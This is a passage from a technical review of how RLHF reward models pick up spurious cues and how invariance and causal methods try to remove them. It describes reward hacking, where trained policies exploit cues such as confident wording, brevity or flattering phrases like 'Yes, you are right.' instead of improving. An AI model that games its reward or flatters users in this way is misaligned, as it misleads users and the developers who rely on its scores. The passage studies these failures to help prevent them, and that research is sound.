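Rewriting tests need a list of features to test. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) made its list by using GPT-4 to label the preference data, which consisted of 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 marked each conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the targets the data were meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident.

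They then fitted a regression to the scores of an open reward model,

score = baseline for the pair + sum of β × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not) + error,

and called each β the feature's imprint. It estimates how many points a feature adds when the other 18 stay the same. Before the reward model had trained on these pairs, the imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 and that of eloquence was 1.40. Afterwards they were 2.09 and 0.81, on a scale running from about −8 to 6. Training had raised the weight on a target and lowered the weight on a spoiler, though without removing it.

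The trained model still gave the higher score to the rejected conversation in 26% of pairs. Many of these apparent errors are probably close calls or doubtful human labels, so spoilers may not be the main reason. GPT-4's labels agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. For 73% of the data, GPT-4's target labels did not separate the two conversations. However, GPT-4 and the reward model could also share a bias.

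An imprint is a correlation adjusted for the other listed features, so an unlisted feature can still distort it. In a more direct test, another language model rewrote 1% of the pairs to change their style but keep their meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only sentiment had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the chosen conversation became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

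### Finding cues inside the network

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for cues without rewriting the text or listing possible cues beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as an apology. A researcher can then remove one feature from the activity and see how the reward changes.

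*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online post, applies this to a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons. The author built a dictionary of 32,000 features for each of six layers and used a fast approximation to find the 300 features that affected the reward most. The author then removed those features one at a time to measure their effects exactly.

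Several of the influential features were superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and so did conceding that the user was right. Including a web address lowered the reward so much that the answer scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. Saying "I don't know" also lowered the reward, and in one conversation, removing the feature for that phrase raised it from 4.79 to 6.02.

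A commenter traced two of these effects to the training data by counting strings. In pairs where only one reply contained a web address, that reply was rejected 940 times and chosen 199 times. For "I don't know", the reply was rejected 230 times and chosen 165 times. The penalty on web addresses thus follows a strong pattern in the labels, perhaps because the assistant often invented the addresses. The reward model learned to penalise the presence of an address, though the fault may have been that the address was false.

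Removing the features seldom accounted for the whole change in reward, and the author examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences. Another commenter pointed out that developers already find strong correlates, such as length, by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. The features could help most in checking these edits, because they can reveal, for example, that a rewrite meant to change only the length also removed the final full stop. The reward model was also weak by later standards, and the author expected a better one to rely on fewer spurious cues.

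### What the pretrained language model contributes

The same post suggests that a reward model learns few new concepts and mostly reuses those of the language model it starts from, but its author calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer had been trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

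Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the questions, models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", lower. The differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

The language models showed the same split before any reward training, in the probabilities they gave to these words. To compare two language models directly, the researchers used the implicit reward from DPO, which is the reward that would turn one model into the other. It depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give a word. That ratio can be huge for words that neither model would produce, so they weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. On this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all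 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, the two needed about 100,000 comparisons to come close together. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Two reward models from another group, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities.

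The box example helps explain why the bias lasts. None of the box comparisons bore on the colour red by itself, and similarly, few comparisons in a preference dataset bear on whether love is greater than freedom. The model's starting point determines any score that the data leave undetermined. This also makes the bias hard to find by inspecting the data, because it need not correspond to any correlation in the labels. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers to questions with no correct answer, where the starting point should matter most. It is less clear how much the starting point affects the ranking of two long answers to a practical question.

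### How much the prompt matters

An accurate, well-written response is still bad if it answers the wrong question, so a reward model has to judge the response in relation to the prompt. Training on comparisons only weakly encourages this. Both responses in a pair are written for the same prompt, and if the better one is usually also more fluent, accurate and complete when read alone, the model can rank most pairs correctly without using the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that most attempts to fix reward models penalise particular correlates and do nothing to make the score depend on the prompt's intent.

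*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested reward models on mathematical problems by deleting parts of the input and measuring how much the score changed. Deleting the question changed the score less than cutting the solution down to its final answer. The paper concludes that scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent and complete than on whether it fits the question.

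That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurement. A worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem, so deleting the question leaves much of its information in the input. The size of a change in score is also hard to interpret. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward r(x, y) leaves the loss unchanged. Deleting the question may therefore change the score through c(x) without affecting how answers are ranked, while even a small change in score may reverse the order of two answers with close scores.

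A later experiment found that the prompt matters a good deal. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared average reward model scores with average human ratings across 378 prompts, each with four answers. With the real prompts, their correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 depending on the reward model. It fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." replaced every prompt, so the scores no longer indicated which questions had received good answers.

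Their scores still clustered by the original prompt, presumably because answers to the same question share a subject and a style that affect the score. In a second dataset, people's average ratings hardly varied between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variation in six models' scores. Current reward models therefore use the prompt, but their scores also partly reflect the topic. This is harmless when choosing between two answers to one question, but it can mislead a developer who compares scores across questions, for example to select training data.

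### From a correlate to reward hacking

Reward hacking is the name for what happens when a policy raises its score by exploiting such cues instead of doing the task better. Lamparth and colleagues produced a clear case while trying to prevent another. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a strong recent reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = learned score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

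The experiment used three values of λ, with four training runs for each. After training, it measured the model's stated confidence and tested its knowledge with free-response trivia questions.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
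| Share of trivia questions answered correctly | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the model also became less accurate on trivia questions and more confident, and its confidence became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have judged the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy did not change during training, which rules out ordinary optimisation against this reward model as the cause.

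Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift in optimization pressure from length to confident wording. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and earlier studies had found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording. The experiment does not isolate the reward model's contribution, because a length penalty might remove hedges, and useful detail with them, even if the learned score did not depend on confidence. Training a policy on the penalty alone would show how much of the change came from the learned score.

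Correlates in text are also linked to one another, so training a model to change one can change the others. The same researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other readers judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the question, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. Explaining to people why they were wrong takes more words, so in such conversations a reward that favours brevity also favours flattery. In the training runs with the length penalty, however, the researchers found no significant change in how often the model gave in to a user who disagreed with it.

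## Can a reward model be trained to ignore nuisance factors?

The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested changes the reward after the reward model has finished training. Other methods change the training itself by adding an invariance penalty, a term that increases the loss when the reward model depends on a nuisance factor. For example, if people want large boxes, size should predict their choices equally well in a warehouse where most large boxes are red and in one where most are blue, but a colour rule that works well in one warehouse will work badly in the other. A reward model limited to relations that hold in both warehouses therefore has to rely on size.

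A strict form of this idea is counterfactual invariance, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write as

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if the nuisance factor had the value z. Because no rewrite changes only an answer's length, practical methods enforce weaker conditions that follow from this one. Some need to know which data came from which setting, and others need to know which factor is the nuisance.

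### Data divided into environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs training data divided into environments. These are groups of examples in which the spurious correlation varies in strength while the causal relation stays the same. The method splits the model into a representation Φ and a predictor w that acts on it, and minimises

sum over environments e of L_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best predictor on Φ in every environment.

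L_e is the ordinary loss in environment e. The condition on w is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice researchers fix w at 1 and minimise

sum over e of [ L_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of L_e(w · Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero when scaling the score up or down would not improve the fit in that environment.

Suppose every pair contains a red box and a blue box, one of them large and the other small. People choose the red box 90% of the time in environment A and 60% of the time in environment B. They choose the large box 80% of the time in both. A score that uses only colour, fitted to equal amounts of data from each environment, predicts red 75% of the time. That is too low for A and too high for B, so the slopes are −0.16 and +0.16 and the penalty is positive. A score that uses only size correctly predicts large 80% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

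If people chose the red box 90% of the time in both environments, the colour score would also have no penalty, and it would fit better than size. IRM cannot reject a correlation that holds in all its environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests the method on shortcuts in text classification, therefore builds environments by varying the strength of each shortcut. A developer with ordinary preference data has to find a natural split, such as by annotator or source, and hope that the correlation varies across it.

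Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, brought IRM to inverse reinforcement learning by treating each expert's demonstrations as an environment. They assume that the experts share a goal but differ in personal preferences. In the basic version of their method, the penalty for expert e is

‖average features in e's demonstrations − average features the model expects‖².

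A reward that explains only the majority's habits fits everyone else's behaviour poorly. In a small grid world, three groups of experts took different paths to the same corner, and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. Ordinary training overfitted to the demonstrated paths, while the penalised reward accounted for all three.

They also tested whether the learned reward was useful for training a new policy. For each of five simulated robots, they learned a reward from ten demonstrations, changed the robot's body mass, trained a policy from scratch on the learned reward, and measured the policy's true return. The table gives results for four of the robots with AIRL, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The smoothness penalty is a general-purpose limit on how fast the reward can change.

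| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty gave the highest return on all five robots with two other base algorithms. It made no significant difference in the unchanged simulator, as expected for a method meant for distribution shift.

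The evidence that the penalty removes spurious correlates is weaker. On three of the four robots in the table, the smoothness penalty achieved most of the same gain without any information about environments, so much of the benefit may come from ordinary regularisation. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and they describe the lack of an automatic way to set it as the method's main limitation. The robots' demonstrations differed only because random noise disturbed some of a trained policy's actions. Demonstrations from experts who want different things would be a harder and more relevant test.

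### When invariant risk minimisation does no better than ordinary training

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective. When the inputs are a linear mixture of causal and nuisance features, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than nuisance features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses nuisance features satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower training loss than the right one, so the objective favors it.

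Two nuisance features can pass the test together even if each would fail alone. Suppose colour is a strong cue and background a weak one in the first environment, and the strengths are reversed in the second. Each cue fails because its best weight differs between the environments. But their sum is equally strong in both, so the same weight on it is best in both, and it passes. A third environment in which both cues are weak would make the sum fail, but images and text have far more nuisance features than a preference dataset has recognisable environments.

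The result for non-linear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only causal features on inputs close to the training data and all features on other inputs. Its invariance penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of nuisance features grows, so it looks almost perfectly invariant on the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a model trained without the penalty on nearly every input, and if the nuisance correlations reverse, it is wrong almost every time. This failure would be particularly bad in a reward model, because optimisation moves the policy's outputs away from the reward model's training data.

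One reply is that the non-linear theorem proves such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. To find it, a network would have to learn to change its rule at the edge of the training data. The robot rewards above did transfer to changed body masses, although the changes were moderate.

More recent theory supports both sides. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show that when environments are diverse enough, and under some regularity conditions, the squared error in locating the invariant features falls in proportion to 1/(nE), where n is the sample size and E is the number of environments. For one kind of shift, the sample size needed to recover these features grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ, so halving γ quadruples the data needed. They also construct problems in which an exhaustive search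 would find the invariant feature but, under a hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the principle behind IRM. A model that minimises training error will use every available correlation, including spurious ones, and the paper argues that a relation that holds across environments is a better guide to what is true. Rosenfeld and colleagues also call invariant prediction promising, but argue that the IRM objective often fails to achieve it.

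### Naming one factor

Preference datasets rarely come with useful environments, but a developer can measure the length of every answer. *ODIN* (2024) was an early method that used this. Its reward model has two linear outputs on top of shared features, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Their sum has to fit the comparisons, and training also minimises

|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length.

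Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length output and optimises the policy against r_Q alone.

On 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of human-rated conversations, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. ODIN then trained policies on r_Q with two reinforcement learning algorithms. At equal length, GPT-4 rated their answers above those of policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary reward included a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies.

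But ODIN's quality output still favours long answers. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN ranked 82.4% of the pairs in that group correctly, but only 45.4% of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. These figures imply that it chose the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. ODIN computes the correlation between score and length over a batch of answers to different prompts, so the correlation can be zero even if the score favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

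Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap in a method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend after training. On general instructions, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length across their five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest models then tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On a set of maths problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher.

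A correlation can also miss differences in spread. If every short answer scores 0 and long answers score +1 or −1 equally often, score and length are uncorrelated, but length still affects the score. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions. For two distributions P and Q,

MMD(P, Q) = largest value of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)²,

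where f can be any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. With a suitable class, the MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. To apply it to length, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into bins and minimise

Bradley–Terry loss + λ · sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other).

An "unconditional" version uses all responses together. A "conditional" version compares preferred responses only with preferred ones, and rejected only with rejected ones.

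One experiment added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of the comparisons and to the rejected answer in the rest. Policies were then trained on the resulting reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and 50 answers were sampled for each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The penalty can therefore suppress a named phrase, but this is weaker evidence that it reduces flattery, because the user in these prompts suggests the correct answer, so "you are right" was true.

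A second experiment used product, restaurant and film reviews. The researchers filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table averages their results over three concepts for each source. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept. Bias is the size of the shift towards one label when the concept appears, and zero is best.

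| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 70.1% accuracy, bias 13.9 | 97.7% accuracy, bias 3.8 | 98.6% accuracy, bias 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% accuracy, bias 18.2 | 88.0% accuracy, bias 11.7 | 57.6% accuracy, bias 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0% accuracy, bias 9.9 | 65.3% accuracy, bias 2.3 | 82.4% accuracy, bias 1.8 |

On the IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty gave the lowest bias and by far the lowest accuracy, most likely because it removed information about sentiment along with information about the concept. Low bias alone does not make a classifier useful, since one that guessed at random would have no bias. A developer who looked only at bias would choose the least accurate of the three models. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between bias and accuracy to future work.

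Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make the related criticism that MMD can force good and bad groups of answers to have similar scores. Their method, DIR, takes the difference between the reward model's internal features for two answers and trains a small classifier to predict from it which answer is longer. The reward model is trained to make that classifier fail while still fitting the comparisons. Because DIR works on pairs, it avoids the problem of mixing prompts.

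DIR reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.53 to 0.47 on RM-Bench, a set of test pairs that varies the style of the answers. The policies improved more clearly. After PPO training with DIR's reward model, a Llama model averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, up from 62.8% before training, while an existing public reward model brought it to 63.3%. But about three-quarters of the 3.4-point gain came from a single trivia benchmark. In another test, the researchers planted false preferences for formatting in about 2% of the training pairs. An ordinary reward model then preferred the version with a list 92.5% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 52.0%. They did not train a policy in that test.

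### Naming several factors at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handle several shortcuts together with a method called PRISM. They start from a set of edits g that alter such things as length or tone but leave the content alone. A kernel κ is a function that measures how similar two responses are. Averaging it over all edited versions of both responses gives an invariant kernel,

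K(y, y′) = average over edits g and g′ of κ(g·y, g′·y′),

which doesn't change when either response is edited.

Nobody can compute this average over every possible edit, so the theory approximates it with random feature maps. These represent each response as a point in space and apply a sample of the edits to it. For each of a set of random directions, they record the share of edited versions whose position along that direction falls below each of a series of thresholds. The resulting list of shares hardly depends on which version of the response was edited, and the dot product of two such lists approximates K.

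The reward model that Ye and colleagues trained uses a simpler construction without any edits. They measure a set of shortcut features Φ_j for each response, including its length, its ratio of distinct words to total words, and GPT-4o's ratings of its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The kernel then compares the two responses in a pair,

K = sum over j of α_j · exp(−(Φ_j(preferred) − Φ_j(rejected))² / ω_j²),

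where the weights α_j add up to 1 and ω_j sets the scale for each feature. The loss is

−average of log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · sum over j of (correlation of r̂ with Φ_j)².

K is close to 1 when the two responses match on every shortcut feature and close to 0 when they differ widely. Subtracting it trains the model to produce a larger score gap on matched pairs, which the shortcuts cannot explain. But λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the paper's training runs, and at that value a matched pair with no score gap affects the model's weights only 5% more than it otherwise would. The correlation term probably accounts for most of the method's effect. Like ODIN's, it captures only linear dependence and pools answers to different prompts.

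The choice of features is also odd. Most preference data are meant to teach helpfulness, so penalizing the reward's correlation with rated helpfulness works directly against the labels.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a reward model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data and 87.0% for the best rival of the same size. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best of 12 other models. Those models were trained on different data, so the small lead could have other causes. RM-Bench also has a hard subset, similar to a swap test, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. PRISM got 46.9% of these pairs right, slightly worse than guessing, and five of the other models did better. However, its scores on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

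Ye and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the best of eight answers and to label data for DPO. In both uses, it gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model or ODIN. Neither use involves the sustained search for high scores that reinforcement learning does, so these are milder tests than the PPO experiments with MMD and DIR.

### How a length penalty can remove content

As an illustration not taken from any of the papers, suppose the true value of an answer is its useful content plus its truthfulness, and length has no value of its own. Content, truthfulness and length each have variance 1. In the training data, length and content have a correlation of 0.8, while truthfulness is unrelated to both. The table compares four reward models. Its last two columns show the share of answer pairs each model would rank correctly, first with the training correlation and then with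 length unrelated to content, assuming normal distributions.

| Reward model | Weights on content, truthfulness, length | Correlation of score with length | Correct, training correlation | Correct, no correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1, 1, 0 | 0.57 | 100% | 100% |
| Biased towards length | 1, 1, 1 | 0.84 | 87% | 80% |
| Penalised until uncorrelated with length | 1, 1, −0.8 | 0 | 81% | 84% |
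| Penalised, unable to subtract length | 0, 1, none | 0 | 75% | 75% |

Even the correct model's score has a correlation of 0.57 with length, because good answers are longer on average. A penalty that drives this correlation to zero makes the model worse. An extra unit of content adds 1 to the score, but it also adds 0.8 units of length on average. The penalty subtracts 0.8 per unit of length, or 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves a net gain of only 0.36. A policy could then raise its score by cutting any unit of useful content that takes up more than 1.25 units of length.

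A model that cannot represent length separately from content has to ignore content altogether, as in the last row. The penalty helps a length-biased model only when the correlation no longer holds, and even then accuracy rises only from 80% to 84%. On data like the training data, the penalised model ranks fewer pairs correctly.

A penalty that compared only answers of equal true value would not change a correct reward model. This requires knowing the true value, but conditional MMD has only a rough substitute, the label that marks an answer as preferred or rejected. Longer answers still tend to be better within the preferred group, so the penalty still removes some information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues call this overcorrection. They point out that a weaker penalty can fix it when the original was too strong, but generally can't when the penalised factor is itself informative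 about quality.

Some researchers instead decide case by case whether a factor is a nuisance. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information, each labelled by whether the difference affects the correct response. A patient's age might matter for a question about dosage but not for one about opening hours. Reinforcement learning then equalises the average reward across the pairs where the demographic difference should not matter. Other methods build the penalty from a person's instructions about the task. Still others, such as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), first try to separate the bias-free part of the representation and then train the reward on that part alone.

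### Factors that nobody named

MMD, ODIN, DIR and PRISM all still allow the reward model to use any factor they don't target. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, their policy became more confident and less accurate. They prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can rule out this kind of shift from one bias to another, even if the test set includes the true rewards. Their proof describes four cases with the same reward model, penalty and test results but different starting policies. After optimisation, the first policy improves without gaining a new bias, the second improves but gains one, the third replaces the old bias with a new one, and the fourth gets worse through overcorrection.

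Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only when the team re-tested them. Twelve others showed an improvement in an optimised policy, but their evaluations did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 were not tested for their effect on a policy's true reward. The team recommends optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. This test can still miss a shift to an unmeasured feature.

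## Can the causal inputs be identified from the data?

Invariance penalties require someone to name the nuisance factor or divide the data into environments. A more ambitious approach is to try to infer from the data which inputs cause people's preferences, and then let the reward depend only on those.

The box example shows a case where the data cannot identify the causal input. Let x be a box's size and s its redness, and suppose that s = g(x) in every training comparison, where g is reversible. For any reward r(x), the reward r(g⁻¹(s)) gives every box in the data the same score as r(x), so the two rewards have the same loss and the same held-out accuracy. A selection rule can still pick one of them, such as the one a network learns faster, but that choice doesn't depend on people's preferences. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a robot policy with the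 same problem. The policy can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying an input, so no amount of data removes this shortcut.

Exceptions to the correlation help identify the causal inputs, but only with a further assumption. In the earlier illustration with noisy inputs, ratings depended on x alone, and the reward model received a noisy reading of x together with a correlate s. The best fit was 0.28 times the reading plus 0.65 times s. A second group of people could care about both the reading and s, with exactly those weights, and give ratings that also vary at random with a variance of 0.14. If all the variables are normally distributed, both groups produce the same joint distribution of readings, correlates and ratings. No statistical test can then distinguish the groups from the data, even though s is spurious for the first and causal for the second. To determine which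 group supplied the data, a developer has to assume something about the noise, or change s while keeping x fixed and ask people for new ratings.

### Choosing among given inputs

De Haan and colleagues, who described the driving network that brakes when the brake light is on, also proposed a way to identify the causal inputs. Their method is for policies that imitate an expert, not for reward models. They tested it on MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they added the expert's previous action to the inputs, which in the Atari games meant printing it as a symbol on the screen. The expert's successive actions tend to be similar, so the previous action predicts the next one without causing it. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted held-out expert actions better than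 the policy without it, but scored worse when it played.

They first checked whether a standard test could find the causes in the recordings alone. The test determines whether an input still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The table gives the results for MountainCar, in bits.

| Input | Information about the action | Information once the previous state and action are known |
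| --- | --- | --- |
| First state variable (a cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second state variable (a cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (a nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

On its own, the nuisance is more informative than one of the causes. After conditioning on the past, all three inputs carry almost no additional information, because the simulator is deterministic and the past fixes the current state exactly. None of them therefore counts as a cause under this test.

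Redundant inputs would cause a similar problem for reward models. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the offset between the arm's tip and the target can be computed from other inputs, so a test of this kind could discard the offset even though it matters most.

The proposed method therefore intervenes, in two stages. The first stage trains a single network to act as a policy for every possible subset of the inputs. A mask G has a 1 for each input that the policy may use and a 0 for each input it may not. The policy is

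π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. Training draws masks at random, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can with whatever inputs remain. It also receives the mask itself, which lets it distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero.

The second stage searches for the best mask, in one of two ways:

- With expert queries, the method runs a mixture of the policies and finds the states where different masks lead to the most different actions. The expert says what to do in those states, and masks that agree with the expert get a higher score.
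- With trial runs, the method picks a mask, lets the policy act with it for one episode, and records the total reward.

Hopper has 14 inputs and so 16,384 masks, too many to try one by one. The method fits a linear model in which each input adds a fixed amount to a mask's score, and as it learns, it more often picks masks that the model predicts will score well. This could fail when two inputs are useful only together, like the conditions that defined a successful scratch in the robot experiments.

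In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs took tens of episodes to find the correct set of inputs and come close to the performance of a policy that never received the nuisance. GAIL, an imitation method that also learns by acting, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Querying an expert also identified the correct inputs in both tasks. It closed only part of the performance gap, but took far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method for asking an expert about states the policy reaches.

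The games did not come with a list of inputs, so the researchers trained an autoencoder to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. With trial runs, the method matched the nuisance-free policy in Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confounded policy in Enduro. Expert queries did not work in the games. The researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect predictor of a high score.

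The method also needs each input to represent a separate property. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, every input contained some of the cause and some of the nuisance. The return fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert queries.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, discusses this method alongside research on causal confusion in reward learning, but no published work appears to apply the method to a reward model. The version with trial runs would be hard to transfer because it needs the true return of each run, and developers train reward models when they have no such measure. The version with queries looks more suitable. A developer could train one reward model on random masks, find pairs of behaviours that the model ranks differently under different masks, and ask people to compare them. For the boxes, this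 would mean asking about a large blue box and a small red one. But somebody would have to produce such a pair first, and the query version performed worse in the original experiments.

Later work on imitation has mostly narrowed the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues used simplified environments with a deliberately added nuisance, and that their method must interact with the environment. It deals only with policies that copy their own previous action, and because this nuisance is known in advance, its method can learn from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only on an episode's starting state, which requires neither an expert nor a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never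 hides an input that influences the expert, although it may leave some nuisances in. They tested it on two simple control tasks, and it too assumes inputs that represent separate properties.

### Splitting a learned representation

A language reward model has no list of inputs to mask, only the internal features of a pretrained network. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, train a network to divide those features into a "causal" part C and a "non-causal" part N. The reward is a linear function of C alone. If h is the network's original summary of a prompt and response, the training loss is

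preference loss using C + λ₁ · KL(C) + λ₂ · KL(N) + λ₃ · ‖h − ĥ‖² − λ₄ · preference loss using N.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The KL terms limit how much information each part can carry by pulling it towards random noise. The fourth term makes it possible to reconstruct h from both parts together, and ĥ is the reconstruction. In the last term, a second predictor, called the adversary, is trained to predict people's choices from N, while the rest of the network is trained to make it fail.

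The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions and on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, then used these models to train policies with PPO. The table compares their method with an ordinary reward model. "Familiar" benchmarks resemble the training data, and "new" ones come from other sources.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Factored reward model |
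| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths pairs ranked correctly, familiar / new | 67.9% / 83.0% | 70.1% / 85.6% |
| Dialogue pairs ranked correctly, familiar / new | 70.6% / 59.7% | 72.3% / 62.3% |
| Policy's maths answers correct, familiar / new | 67.8% / 83.1% | 74.0% / 89.6% |
| Familiar dialogue pairs ranked correctly after training with a planted phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Score falls when a correct final answer is made wrong | 65.0% | 86.1% |

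The policy gains look large, but another method that does not split the features reached 72.5% and 88.5%. The last two rows are more direct evidence about spurious correlates. In the planted-phrase test, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, and to 30% of both in testing. Compared with training on clean data, the factored model lost 1.7 points of accuracy and the ordinary model lost 11.4. In the last test, they changed only the final answer of a maths solution, which is as close to a clean intervention on a causal feature as text allows.

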